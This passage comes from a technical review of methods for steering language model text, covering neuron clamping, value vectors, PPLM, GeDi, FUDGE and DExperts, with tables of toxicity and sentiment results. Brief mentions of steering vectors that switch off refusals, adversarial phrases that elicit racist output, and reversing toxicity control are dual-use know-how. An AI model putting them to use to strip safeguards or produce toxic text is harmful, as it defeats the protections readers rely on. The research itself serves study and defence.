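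At the point of balance, expert units produced more fluent text than FUDGE or the version of the Plug and Play Language Model that steers towards a list of words. A separate model scored fluency by perplexity, where lower is better. For "woman", the median perplexity was 69.5 with expert units, 85.4 with FUDGE and 288.2 with the plug-and-play method. The results for "man" were similar. Expert units also generated text 7.3 times faster than the plug-and-play method, which computes gradients during generation.

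The comparison probably favors expert units. Suau and colleagues gave both competing methods a one-word list, "woman" or "man", which encouraged them to repeat that word. FUDGE reached balance only when it produced the listed word with a probability above 0.9. Suau and colleagues concede that a richer list might help, but say it is not obvious how to choose one. The test also counts pronouns, and balancing them is a much narrower goal than controlling topic or tone. For other concepts, the evidence is again sample text.

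In a separate check that supports the ranking, the top 30 units changed the pronouns more than any lower-ranked group of 30 and more than random groups. But the effect did not fall steadily with rank. For "man", it rose again at units 121 to 150, so either some effective units were missing from the top 30 or units work in combinations that ranking them one by one cannot reveal.

Suau and colleagues also found that setting a concept's expert units to zero did not remove the concept, which would make sense if other units also represent it. A unit can therefore be useful for adding a concept without being useful for removing it.

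### Promoting value vectors to reduce toxicity

Geva and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on token scores rather than by what activates them. They multiplied a neuron's value vector, v_i, by E, the final matrix that GPT-2 uses to score tokens. The product E·v_i is how much neuron i raises or lowers each token's score per unit of activation. For one value vector, the highest-scoring tokens include "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

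To test whether this holds beyond a few good examples, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for common themes in the 30 top tokens of randomly chosen value vectors. In GPT-2, the students could link 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The researchers think these figures are too low because the task is so hard.

Geva and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers work mostly by promoting tokens. A few neurons strongly promote the tokens that reach the top of the model's predictions. Tokens that lose the top place get scores near zero, so they lose it because other tokens overtake them. This suggested reducing toxicity by promoting harmless concepts instead of suppressing toxic ones. Geva and colleagues picked 10 value vectors by hand whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They then set the activations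 of the corresponding neurons to 3, a high value.

The test used 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations. Perplexity, used here to measure damage to the model, was not reported for the word filter.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| 10 value vectors chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
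| 10 value vectors chosen by the toxicity classifier | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing (lowers the probability of words that a toxic instruction promotes) | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Filter that bans a list of words | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors nearly halved the toxic share and beat both alternatives, but they also produced the highest perplexity in the table. They did far better than vectors a classifier chose for being non-toxic in general, so the method depended on a person recognising which concepts would help.

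In the earlier formula, this is vector addition with the sum of a few value vectors, and it needs no contrasting prompts or labelled texts. Two follow-ups, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), also amplify, reverse and suppress the activations of toxic value vectors, but then treat toxicity as a global subspace (a set of directions) rather than a list of separate vectors.

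### When a concept has no neuron of its own

Neuron control works best if one neuron stands for one concept, but most concepts involve many neurons, and most neurons respond to several concepts. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes the second difficulty, known as polysemanticity, as a core problem for analyzing single neurons.

A neuron's label can be narrower than what the neuron responds to. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron that turned out, when researchers tried new contexts, to respond to racing in general. Anyone who used it to make a model write about horses might have got text about cars instead. The expert units have the same problem. In RoBERTa, a transformer that reads text but doesn't generate it, Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept and measured the overlap between concepts. For "chair" and "table", the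 shared units made up 45.8% of all the units in either group. Since the groups are the same size, about 63% of the top "chair" units were also top "table" units. Two random groups of that size would share about 1%.

Some concepts involve more neurons than others. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that some word classes, such as interjections, depend on few neurons, while others, such as verbs, involve many. In the smallest GPT-2, the closest thing to a sentiment neuron is a sentiment direction in the residual stream. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that various neurons write to this direction, each handling a special case. One activates on words like "however" after something negative, and another on negative words that follow a contraction such as "don't".

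Some geometry shows what this costs. Suppose that a concept's direction d is an equal mix of the output vectors of n neurons, and that these vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Someone changes only k of the neurons, by equal amounts, until the residual stream has moved one unit along d. It has then also moved

√(n/k − 1)

units in directions that have nothing to do with the concept. For a concept spread over 100 neurons, using one neuron gives an unwanted shift of about 9.9 units for each useful one. With ten neurons the unwanted shift is 3, and with all 100 it is zero. Real output vectors are not at right angles, so the figures only illustrate the trend.

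This explains why changing a few neurons often either does too little or damages the text. It also suggests subtracting the average activations of two sets of texts instead. The resulting direction already includes every neuron involved, in roughly the right proportions, so nobody has to decide which neurons matter. But it also includes whatever else distinguishes the two sets, as the smile vector did.

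### Neurons against whole-layer vectors

Researchers have since compared the two approaches, and the results conflict. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tried to make two Arabic language models write in regional dialects instead of formal standard Arabic. For neuron steering, they selected neurons that were often active on a dialect and rarely on other varieties, and multiplied their activations by 2 or 4. For vector steering, they averaged the difference in activations between dialect sentences and their standard Arabic equivalents, using up to 12,000 pairs per dialect. They then added this average to the residual stream at one layer.

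The vectors did significantly better in 38 of 40 statistical tests. When Elozeiri and colleagues had another AI model rate Egyptian output from the Fanar model on a five-point scale, the unsteered model scored 3.18, neuron steering 3.03 and vector steering 4.45. With prompts in standard Arabic, neuron steering produced no dialect, while the vectors produced some. Elozeiri and colleagues explain the gap by showing that only 5% to 21% of each dialect vector lies within the directions that the selected neurons can write.

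Their setup may exaggerate the difference, because the neurons were scaled and the vector was added. If dialect neurons are nearly inactive on a standard Arabic prompt, doubling their activations has almost no effect. Clamping them, as Suau and colleagues did, would have been a stronger test. Vector steering also had failures. Human judges rated Fanar's Moroccan output lower overall with the vector than without it, because the steered output was less fluent and coherent.

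Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. Their method, AUSteer, scales at most 100 single entries of a model's activations, chosen because they are consistently higher or consistently lower for good answers than for bad ones. In Gemma-2-9B, contrastive activation addition changes all 3,584 entries of the residual stream at a layer. The model's average accuracy over five tests of reasoning and mathematics was 78.2% without steering, 81.1% with contrastive activation addition, and 84.0% with AUSteer.

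To show why steering fewer entries might be better, Feng and colleagues steered every fourth entry of one attention head in Llama 2, one at a time, and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Some entries raised accuracy and others lowered it. The best single entry gave 74.5%, compared with 70.5% for the unsteered model and 73.7% for the better of two methods that steered the whole head. The 74.5% overstates that entry's benefit because it was chosen from 32 by its score, but the mixture of helpful and harmful entries is clear.

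Part of AUSteer's advantage comes from changing each entry in proportion to its current value, so the shift adapts to the input. When Feng and colleagues added a fixed amount to the selected entries instead, average accuracy on Gemma fell from 84.0% to 82.1%. This was still about one point higher than contrastive activation addition, so the choice of entries seems to account for only about a third of AUSteer's lead over that method.

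Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, also got good results by changing few units, but they had to search for them. They started from the difference in average activations between prompts where the model does a task and prompts where it doesn't, used gradients to estimate each unit's effect on the right answer, and then repeatedly adjusted which units to change and by how much. On 12 short tasks, such as translating a word into French or naming a capital, they typically needed to change only 1 to 64 units in the attention heads. This beat a whole-layer vector computed from examples, and often matched a prompt with ten worked examples.

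The adjustment step matters because units interact. Ernst and colleagues found that some of the 16 units with the largest expected benefit for translation into French actually lowered the score of the right answer, and that the best strength for one unit depended on the strength of another. Ranking units one at a time, as the expert-unit method does, misses both effects. On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended text generation covering several hundred concepts, the sparse method performed about as well as other recent methods when it could change more units.

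Whole-layer vectors may also depend on a minority of their entries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. They could discard 85% to 96% of the entries and keep most of the effect, and vectors from different methods shared some of the important entries. This fits the results of Feng's and Ernst's groups better than the idea that every entry matters. But even 4% of a vector with several thousand entries is well over a hundred numbers, far more than a single sentiment neuron.

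*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that a unit's interpretability only weakly predicts how useful it is for steering, although units with a single meaning cause fewer side effects. Researchers looking for such units have moved from a model's own neurons to learned units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and people steer by clamping the coefficient of one direction. As with neurons, changing the coefficient from a to b adds (b − a) times its direction to the activation vector. Ernst and colleagues note that such a direction usually changes many neurons at once. Steering with learned units still involves a trade-off between strength and quality. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that in a 2025 comparison of steering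 methods, instruction following declined under every method as steering strength increased.

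## Plug-and-play language models: gradient steps at every token

Neuron control works only if someone can find a few units that track the desired property. Gradients make that search unnecessary. If a score measures how well a text fits the property and varies smoothly with the model's activations, its gradient gives the direction in which to move all the activations at once to raise the score. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied this to GPT-2. Before each new token, the method (PPLM) computes how to change the model's stored activations to make the text more positive, for example, or more political. It changes them slightly and then picks the token.

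Most of the group worked at Uber's AI lab. They took the name and the underlying idea from an earlier method for generating images.

### The image method behind the name

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted to generate pictures of a requested category without training a new generator for each one. They started from the identity

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

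Here x is an image and y is a label such as "piano". The first factor measures how plausible x is as an image, and the second is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label. For a fixed label, p(y) is the same for every image, so dividing by it gives

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An image scores well only if both factors are high. Without p(x), the search tends to produce "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but the classifier labels with high confidence.

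To find good images, Nguyen and colleagues start with an arbitrary x and repeat the step

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves x towards looking more like an ordinary image, the ε₂ term moves it towards the requested label, and the noise adds variety. Stepping directly in pixels worked poorly, so the method applies the same rule to a latent vector h, made of activations from one layer of an image classifier, and uses a generator trained to turn such vectors back into pictures. The gradient of the label's score flows back through the generator to h.

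The classifier can be swapped without retraining the generator. When Nguyen and colleagues plugged in a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, the generator produced alleys and hotel rooms, categories it had never been trained on. Plugging in a captioning network gave a crude text-to-image system. Its pictures were worse, and some were fooling images, which the captioning network scored highly even though they didn't look like what the caption described.

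### From images to text

In PPLM, x is a text and a is an attribute such as "positive" or "about politics":

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x)

GPT-2 supplies p(x), and a much smaller attribute model supplies p(a|x). Suppose GPT-2 assigns sentence A 20 times the probability of sentence B, but the attribute model gives A a 1% chance of being about politics and B a 90% chance. The products are 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for A and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for B, so B is 4.5 times as likely as A when the sentence must be about politics.

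Computing the product for a given sentence is easy, but finding sentences with a high product is hard. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an article by the same researchers, describes generating sentences until one passes the test. This could take far too long, because most sentences are about something else. PPLM instead changes activations during generation to make suitable sentences more likely.

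The formula motivates PPLM, but PPLM is not guaranteed to generate texts in proportion to p(a|x) p(x), because its update has no noise term and takes only a few steps per token. The image method does include noise, which makes it an approximate way of sampling from p(x|y).

### Two attribute models

The simpler attribute model is a bag of words, which is a list of words associated with a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives those words as the next token:

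log p(a|x) = log(p[w₁] + p[w₂] + … + p[w_k])

It needs no training. Dathathri and colleagues wrote lists for seven topics. The one for space has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

The words on a list do not count equally. Differentiating the score gives

∇ log(Σ p[w_i]) = Σ (p[w_i] / Σ p[w_j]) ∇ log p[w_i]

so each word pulls in proportion to its share of the list's total probability. If one word already has 95% of that total, it gets 95% of the weight. ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022), an independent study of the method, shows the effect with the list "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance". Most of the generated text was about sport. Giving the rarer words larger weights in the sum moved the text towards technical subjects.

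Sentiment is hard to capture in a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a probe for it. The probe is a single-layer classifier that takes GPT-2's final-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of a sentence. They trained it on film reviews labelled with five grades of sentiment. It has 1,025 parameters per grade, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model they used.

The probe has to score the text including the next token, but gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. Dathathri and colleagues therefore feed the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model gives "good" 70% and "bad" 30%, the input is 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times that of "bad". The model processes this average as if it were the next token, and the probe scores the result. The gradient is a biased estimate because no real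 token has such an embedding, but alternatives they considered would have been slower.

Any score with a gradient will work, and several can be added together. One example combined word lists for winter, politics and kitchens with a score for positive sentiment. The generated text began with Vladimir Putin signing a law about state oil companies and then moved on to praise for frozen food.

### One token, step by step

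Dathathri and colleagues call GPT-2's store of earlier keys and values H. They change nothing else, because earlier text affects later predictions only through this store. Their GPT-2 has 24 layers with 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries each, so H contains 49,152 numbers for every token. The steps for choosing one new token are:

1. Run the unmodified model on the text so far and keep its next-token probabilities, p.
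2. Set the change ΔH to zero.
3. Run the latest token through the model using H + ΔH as the store, and compute the attribute score, log p(a|H + ΔH).
4. Run a backward pass, which works back from the score through the layers. It gives the gradient g, meaning the rate at which the score would rise if each number in the store increased slightly.
5. Update the change: ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for a total of 3 to 10 updates.
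7. Run the latest token through the model once more with the final store, which gives new probabilities p̃.
8. Combine p̃ with p, keep the ten most probable tokens, and draw one of them at random.

In step 5, α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, computed separately for each layer. With γ = 1, which Dathathri and colleagues used for sentiment, every update has length α regardless of the gradient's length. At their settings of α = 0.03 and ten updates, each layer's store moves by at most 0.3 per new token.

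For topics, they scaled the updates differently, because a passage about space should mention a planet at some point but not at every position. They divided each gradient by the largest gradient length seen so far in the passage, which makes the update smaller where a listed word is unlikely to fit. They also changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent text. For sentiment, they changed all the stored keys and values.

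Uber AI's *run pplm*, a script that implements the method, carries the altered keys and values over to the next token and changes them again, so the changes accumulate. The words already written stay the same, but the model uses altered keys and values for them when it generates later tokens.

### Two safeguards for fluency

If the updates followed only the attribute score, the text would soon become incoherent. The Uber article gives the example of a model pushed only towards positivity, which can produce "great great great great great", the textual counterpart of a fooling image. PPLM uses p(x) in two ways to prevent this.

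The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ p̃[w] log(p̃[w] / p[w])

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero if the two distributions are the same. PPLM multiplies it by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before computing the gradient, so that each update also tends to keep the predictions close to GPT-2's.

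The second safeguard acts on the output in step 8. PPLM draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

(1/β) p̃^γ_gm p^(1 − γ_gm)

Here β makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent γ_gm sets how much weight the changed model gets, from 0 (only the original model) to 1 (only the changed model). Dathathri and colleagues found that values from 0.8 to 0.95 work well.

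For example, suppose that only three tokens can follow "The potato", and that the update has made "experiment" much more likely.

| Next token | Original p | Changed p̃ | Fused, exponent 0.9 | Fused, exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| salad | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| experiment | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

For "experiment" with an exponent of 0.9, the calculation is 0.60^0.9 × 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.40. The three products add up to 0.84, so the rescaled probability is 0.40/0.84 ≈ 0.48. Fusion therefore restrains the change only mildly. Even a token that GPT-2 gives a one-in-a-million probability keeps about a quarter of its weight before rescaling, since 0.000001^0.1 ≈ 0.25. This helps explain why large steps can still produce nonsense.

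### How PPLM answers the four questions

PPLM finds its vector by gradient ascent on a score for the desired topic or property. It adds the vector to the keys and values at every layer, for either the last five tokens or all of them. It computes a new vector for each token because the gradient depends on all the preceding text, although in special cases such a gradient reduces to a fixed vector. PPLM needs a word list for a topic, or a labelled dataset for a property that requires a probe.

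In PPLM's version of the formula h → h + c·v, h is the whole key-value store and c·v is the sum of several normalised gradients. This sum is specific to one position in one text, so it can't be saved and applied elsewhere. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls steering vectors "lightweight" and "reusable" compared with gradient-based methods like PPLM.

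### Topic and sentiment on GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2: unmodified, with ranking, with changed activations, and with both. Ranking means generating ten texts, discarding repetitive ones, and keeping those with the highest attribute scores. For topics, they produced 420 texts per version from 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on". For sentiment, they produced 90 from 15 openings, such as "The chicken".

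Nine paid annotators saw the texts in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. They marked which text matched the attribute better, or chose both or neither. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
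| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed activations only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Changing the activations accounted for most of the control over topic, and fluency barely fell. The full method succeeded on 69.4% of texts for politics but only 27.2% for the military.

For sentiment, neither changing the activations nor ranking was enough alone. Changing the activations also lowered fluency by three quarters of a point, and ranking recovered about two thirds of the loss. Perplexity, which Dathathri and colleagues measured with a separate language model, did not reflect this loss. It was 42.1 for unmodified GPT-2 and 41.8 with changed activations.

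The probe was trained only on film reviews, but it also steered texts that began "The potato" or "The country". Changing GPT-2's activations raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but raised the share of negative texts only from 34.8% to 37.8%.

### Comparisons with other methods

The researchers also compared the full method with three alternatives. The first was CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, over four times as many as their GPT-2, trained to respond to about 50 fixed control codes. The second was a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positive text by reinforcement learning from human judgements. The third, weighted decoding, directly raises the probabilities of suitable tokens without changing the activations.

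| Alternative | Task | Alternative's score | PPLM's score in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Topic | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Topic | 35.7% | 47.8% |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Positive sentiment | 26.7% | 84.4% |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 18.9% | 61.1% |

PPLM's score changes from row to row because annotators judged texts in pairs and some comparisons covered fewer topics or only one sentiment. Only the gap within each row is meaningful. The paper's main sentiment table lists the fine-tuned GPT-2 at 13.3%. This is half the figure in the detailed results, apparently because the average counts negative texts as failures, although this model was not meant to write them.

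PPLM thus roughly matched a much larger model trained for control, without training the language model. The comparison with the fine-tuned GPT-2 is less clear, because annotators strongly preferred PPLM but an automatic sentiment classifier rated the two about equally, at 77.8% for the fine-tuned model and 78.8% for PPLM.

### Toxicity

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a probe on labelled online comments and moved the activations against its gradient. They first tried this on ten nonsense phrases that a search program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 continuations of each phrase. The share labelled toxic fell from 63.6% to 4.6%, with a sharp drop for every phrase.

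The results on ordinary prompts were mixed. With single-word prompts, the toxic share went from 10% to 6% for "Asians", from 12% to 4% for "Jews", and from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant. Each prompt had only 50 texts, so halving a 10% rate would mean just two or three fewer toxic texts. The experiment shows that PPLM can counter an attack that makes most of the output toxic, but it provides little evidence about ordinary use. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use nearly the same method to make a model more toxic.

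### Does changing activations beat changing outputs?

Dathathri and colleagues argue that shifting activations is more effective than reweighting the output distribution. Shifting activations raised topic matches by 35.8 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for ranking, and weighted decoding also did worse than PPLM. In their explanation, weighted decoding can promote only the words on the list, while a change inside the model also makes related words more likely. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

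The argument is plausible, but the experiments support it less well than the topic averages suggest. For sentiment, ranking alone did as well as changing activations alone. When the target was clickbait, changing activations alone scored 33.3%, below the 36.3% of unmodified GPT-2, and only the combination of ranking and changed activations did well, at 60.7%.

Ranking was also easy to beat on topics. If each of ten GPT-2 texts had an independent 11.1% chance of being on topic, a perfect judge would choose three of which about 36% were on topic, on average. Ranking by the word-list score reached 15.8%, so the score measured topic poorly, and a better one could have narrowed the gap considerably.

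Weighted decoding was also at a disadvantage, since Dathathri and colleagues report only one strength for topics, which multiplied each listed word's probability by 11 before rescaling. They describe it as a weak baseline, but it scored higher than the full PPLM method on two of the seven topics, with 63.3% against 40.6% for legal text and 33.3% against 27.2% for military text, although these figures come from different sets of comparisons.

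### Settings, failures and cost

PPLM has at least seven settings, including the step size, the number of updates, the strengths of the two safeguards and the number of texts to rank. The step size matters most. When a text beginning "The potato" was steered towards science, a step of 0.01 gave a passage about research into the potato's health effects, but at 0.05 the text kept repeating "experiment". Updating only the first 20 tokens reduced this repetition. Unlikely pairings, such as a text about religion that begins "The pizza", needed a step two or three times the usual size.

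Good settings do not transfer reliably. Dathathri and colleagues warn on the page for their published code that the best values for the main released models differ from those in the paper by a factor of roughly five.

*PPLM Revisited* reports the same difficulty. When its released notebook steered continuations of "The potato" towards the military, only one of three texts contained a military word, and that one read more like a text about cooking. After tuning, all three contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes. A test of 400 random combinations of four settings then showed a trade-off between fluency and variety. Higher values generally gave more fluent text, but lower values gave less repetition.

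They also compared word lists with prompts. A list of 50 machine-learning terms without a prompt produced vaguely technical text, while the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" without a list produced text about machine learning. The comparison rests on a handful of samples that the group judged themselves, but it suggests that for narrow subjects a good opening sentence can steer the text better than PPLM's word lists.

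Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, including two of PPLM's creators, applied the method to dialogue in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020). Madaan, Bedathur and Saha used it to rewrite existing sentences as test cases for other software in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022). They steered BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input, with about 100 gradient steps per text. They add ΔH to the last hidden state, just before the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. Because that matrix is linear, ΔH adds a fixed amount to each token's score, so their method is closer to changing outputs than PPLM is.

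PPLM's most serious limit is the amount of computation it needs. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and PPLM needs several for every token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) estimates that PPLM adds three times the computation of ordinary generation, but it assumes a single update per token. At that rate, the three updates used for topics add nine times the ordinary computation, and the ten used for sentiment add thirty. Ranking multiplies the total by ten, because the model writes ten texts to keep one. The 73.7% sentiment result therefore took roughly 300 times the computation of plain GPT-2 text, not counting the extra passes for the safeguards and the blended token. *GeDi* (2020) reports stronger control of sentiment than PPLM at more than 30 times the speed, using a method that only reweights the output.

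## Control at the output probabilities after 2020

PPLM controlled a model's text by changing its activations, but it needed several gradient computations for every token. Over the next few years, many researchers who wanted to use less computation changed the frozen model's next-token probabilities instead, an approach called decoding-time control. This approach also suited GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online interface that returned token probabilities but no activations or gradients.

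A method that adjusts output probabilities must estimate how well each candidate token fits the desired property. GPT-2 has about 50,000 candidates at each step, so the estimates must take little compute.

### GeDi: two runs of a small model

An ordinary classifier would have to read the text once for each candidate token. *GeDi*, from researchers at Salesforce, avoids this with a class-conditional language model, which is a language model trained on texts that each begin with a control code such as "positive" or "negative". One run with each code gives the probabilities of all candidate tokens at once. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of probabilities into a classification. If s is the text so far, w a candidate token, c the desired code and c̄ the opposite one, and the two codes are equally likely beforehand, then

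P(c | s, w) = P(s, w | c) / (P(s, w | c) + P(s, w | c̄))

The method multiplies the large model's probability for w by this number, raised to a power ω greater than 1 for stronger control:

P_new(w | s) ∝ P_LM(w | s) · P(c | s, w)^ω

For example, suppose that both codes make the text so far equally likely, and that "wonderful" has a probability of 2% after the positive code and 0.5% after the negative one. Its score is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. If "cinematic" has a probability of 3% after both codes, its score is 0.5, which favours neither. (The full method also rescales for the length of the text and removes some low-scoring tokens.)

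The "cinematic" case matters because the small model learned sentiment from film reviews. Annotators thought 61% of the continuations of book passages resembled film reviews when the small model wrote them by itself with the positive code, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2-XL. Guidance cancels whatever the two codes have in common.

Annotators also rated the tone of the book continuations from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Unmodified GPT-2-XL scored 3.18. When the target was positive, GeDi scored 3.65 and PPLM 3.53. When it was negative, GeDi scored 1.98 and PPLM 2.62. With only 50 prompts per method, the positive scores are too close to show which method worked better, but the negative scores are clearer evidence for GeDi.

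### FUDGE: a classifier that predicts how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, returned to the formula behind PPLM and applied it one token at a time:

P(w | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, w) · P(w | s)

Here a is the desired attribute. The language model supplies P(w | s), and a small classifier supplies P(a | s, w). The classifier takes unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein trained it on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text. To save time, the method scores only the language model's 200 most likely tokens.

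Because the method makes predictions about the finished text, it can favor words that make a listed word more likely later. Given a word list about space, it generated a passage describing "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list, but it made "Earth", which was, a natural word to follow. PPLM instead raises the probability of listed words at the next position.

Yang and Klein repeated PPLM's topic experiment without the ranking step. Annotators who compared the two methods marked 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's as on topic, and rated their fluency similarly (4.16 and 4.05 out of 5). PPLM's creators had reported a similar 46.9% without ranking, so Yang and Klein seem to have run PPLM fairly. However, FUDGE's topic classifier needed training on text from a set of 10 million GPT-2 samples, whereas PPLM's word lists need no training.

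A harder test was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-2 21%, and PPLM never. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the automatic checker was too narrow, rejecting archaic pronunciations, for example. Yang and Klein found that the probes they trained for PPLM were very poor at predicting metre and rhyme. They suggested that this information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last layer, whereas FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input.

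### DExperts: adding a difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dispensed with the classification step. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired property, called the expert, and another on text with the opposite property, called the anti-expert. At each token, they combined the scores that the models produce before the softmax, called logits:

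z_new = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the frozen base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. This is equivalent to multiplying each token's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which a model trained on toxic text tends to continue with "her". The table shows an example with invented numbers for three tokens and α = 2, the strength they used for toxicity.

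| Token | Base z | Expert z⁺ | Anti-expert z⁻ | Shift 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 58% | 9% |
| his | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 21% | 67% |
| the | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21% | 24% |

The two tuned models agree on "the", so its score does not change. Its probability rises slightly only because "her" has lost so much.

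DExperts (2021) multiplies a contrastive difference by a coefficient and adds it to a frozen model's output scores. Activation addition did the same with activations two years later, using the difference between two prompts given to one model instead of between two fine-tuned models. DExperts has to recompute its difference for every token, so three models run at once.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether one side of the contrast is enough. They used the base model as its own expert, which gives

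z_new = (1 + α)z − αz⁻

Using only an anti-expert worked for toxicity but did not reliably turn text positive. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, the full method made 36.4% of continuations positive, while the version with only a negative anti-expert made 4.4% positive.

### Speed and quality compared with PPLM

All three methods were much faster than PPLM. The two sets of timings below use different base models and text lengths, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

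| Measurement | Plain GPT-2 | GeDi | DExperts | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GeDi*: seconds per token, GPT-2-XL | 0.060 | 0.095 | not tested | 3.116 |
| Liu and colleagues: seconds per 20-token text, GPT-2 Large | 0.094 | 0.276 | 0.240 | 25.39 |

In the first row, GeDi is about 33 times as fast as PPLM. In the second row, GeDi is 92 times as fast as PPLM, and DExperts with medium-sized experts is 106 times as fast. Yang and Klein report that FUDGE needed 15 minutes for all 420 topic texts, while PPLM needed a few hours.

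Liu and colleagues also compared quality on GPT-2 Large. For toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless openings and counted the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. For sentiment, they used openings that GPT-2 continues positively about half the time. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only a tenth of the openings.

| Method | Openings with a toxic text | Perplexity (toxicity) | Positive texts | Perplexity (sentiment) |
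|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 52.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 86.0% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 94.5% | 45.8 |

PPLM had almost no effect here, which conflicts with its respectable sentiment ratings in the *GeDi* comparison. Its settings may be part of the reason, because Liu and colleagues chose them using 20 openings from the toxicity test and lacked the resources for another search on sentiment. The sentiment test may also have favoured DExperts, since its experts were trained on the same collection of film reviews as the automatic classifier that judged the output.

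The toxicity figures also suggest a larger difference than a reader would notice, because an opening counts against a method if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. When human judges compared pairs of single texts, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

### Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) kept GPT-2 frozen and trained vectors to place before the input. These vectors fill a few extra positions, ten by default, that contain no words. At every layer, the positions have keys and values learned by gradient descent, and later tokens attend to them as if they were earlier text. Unlike PPLM's changes to the same store of keys and values, a trained prefix stays the same for every input.

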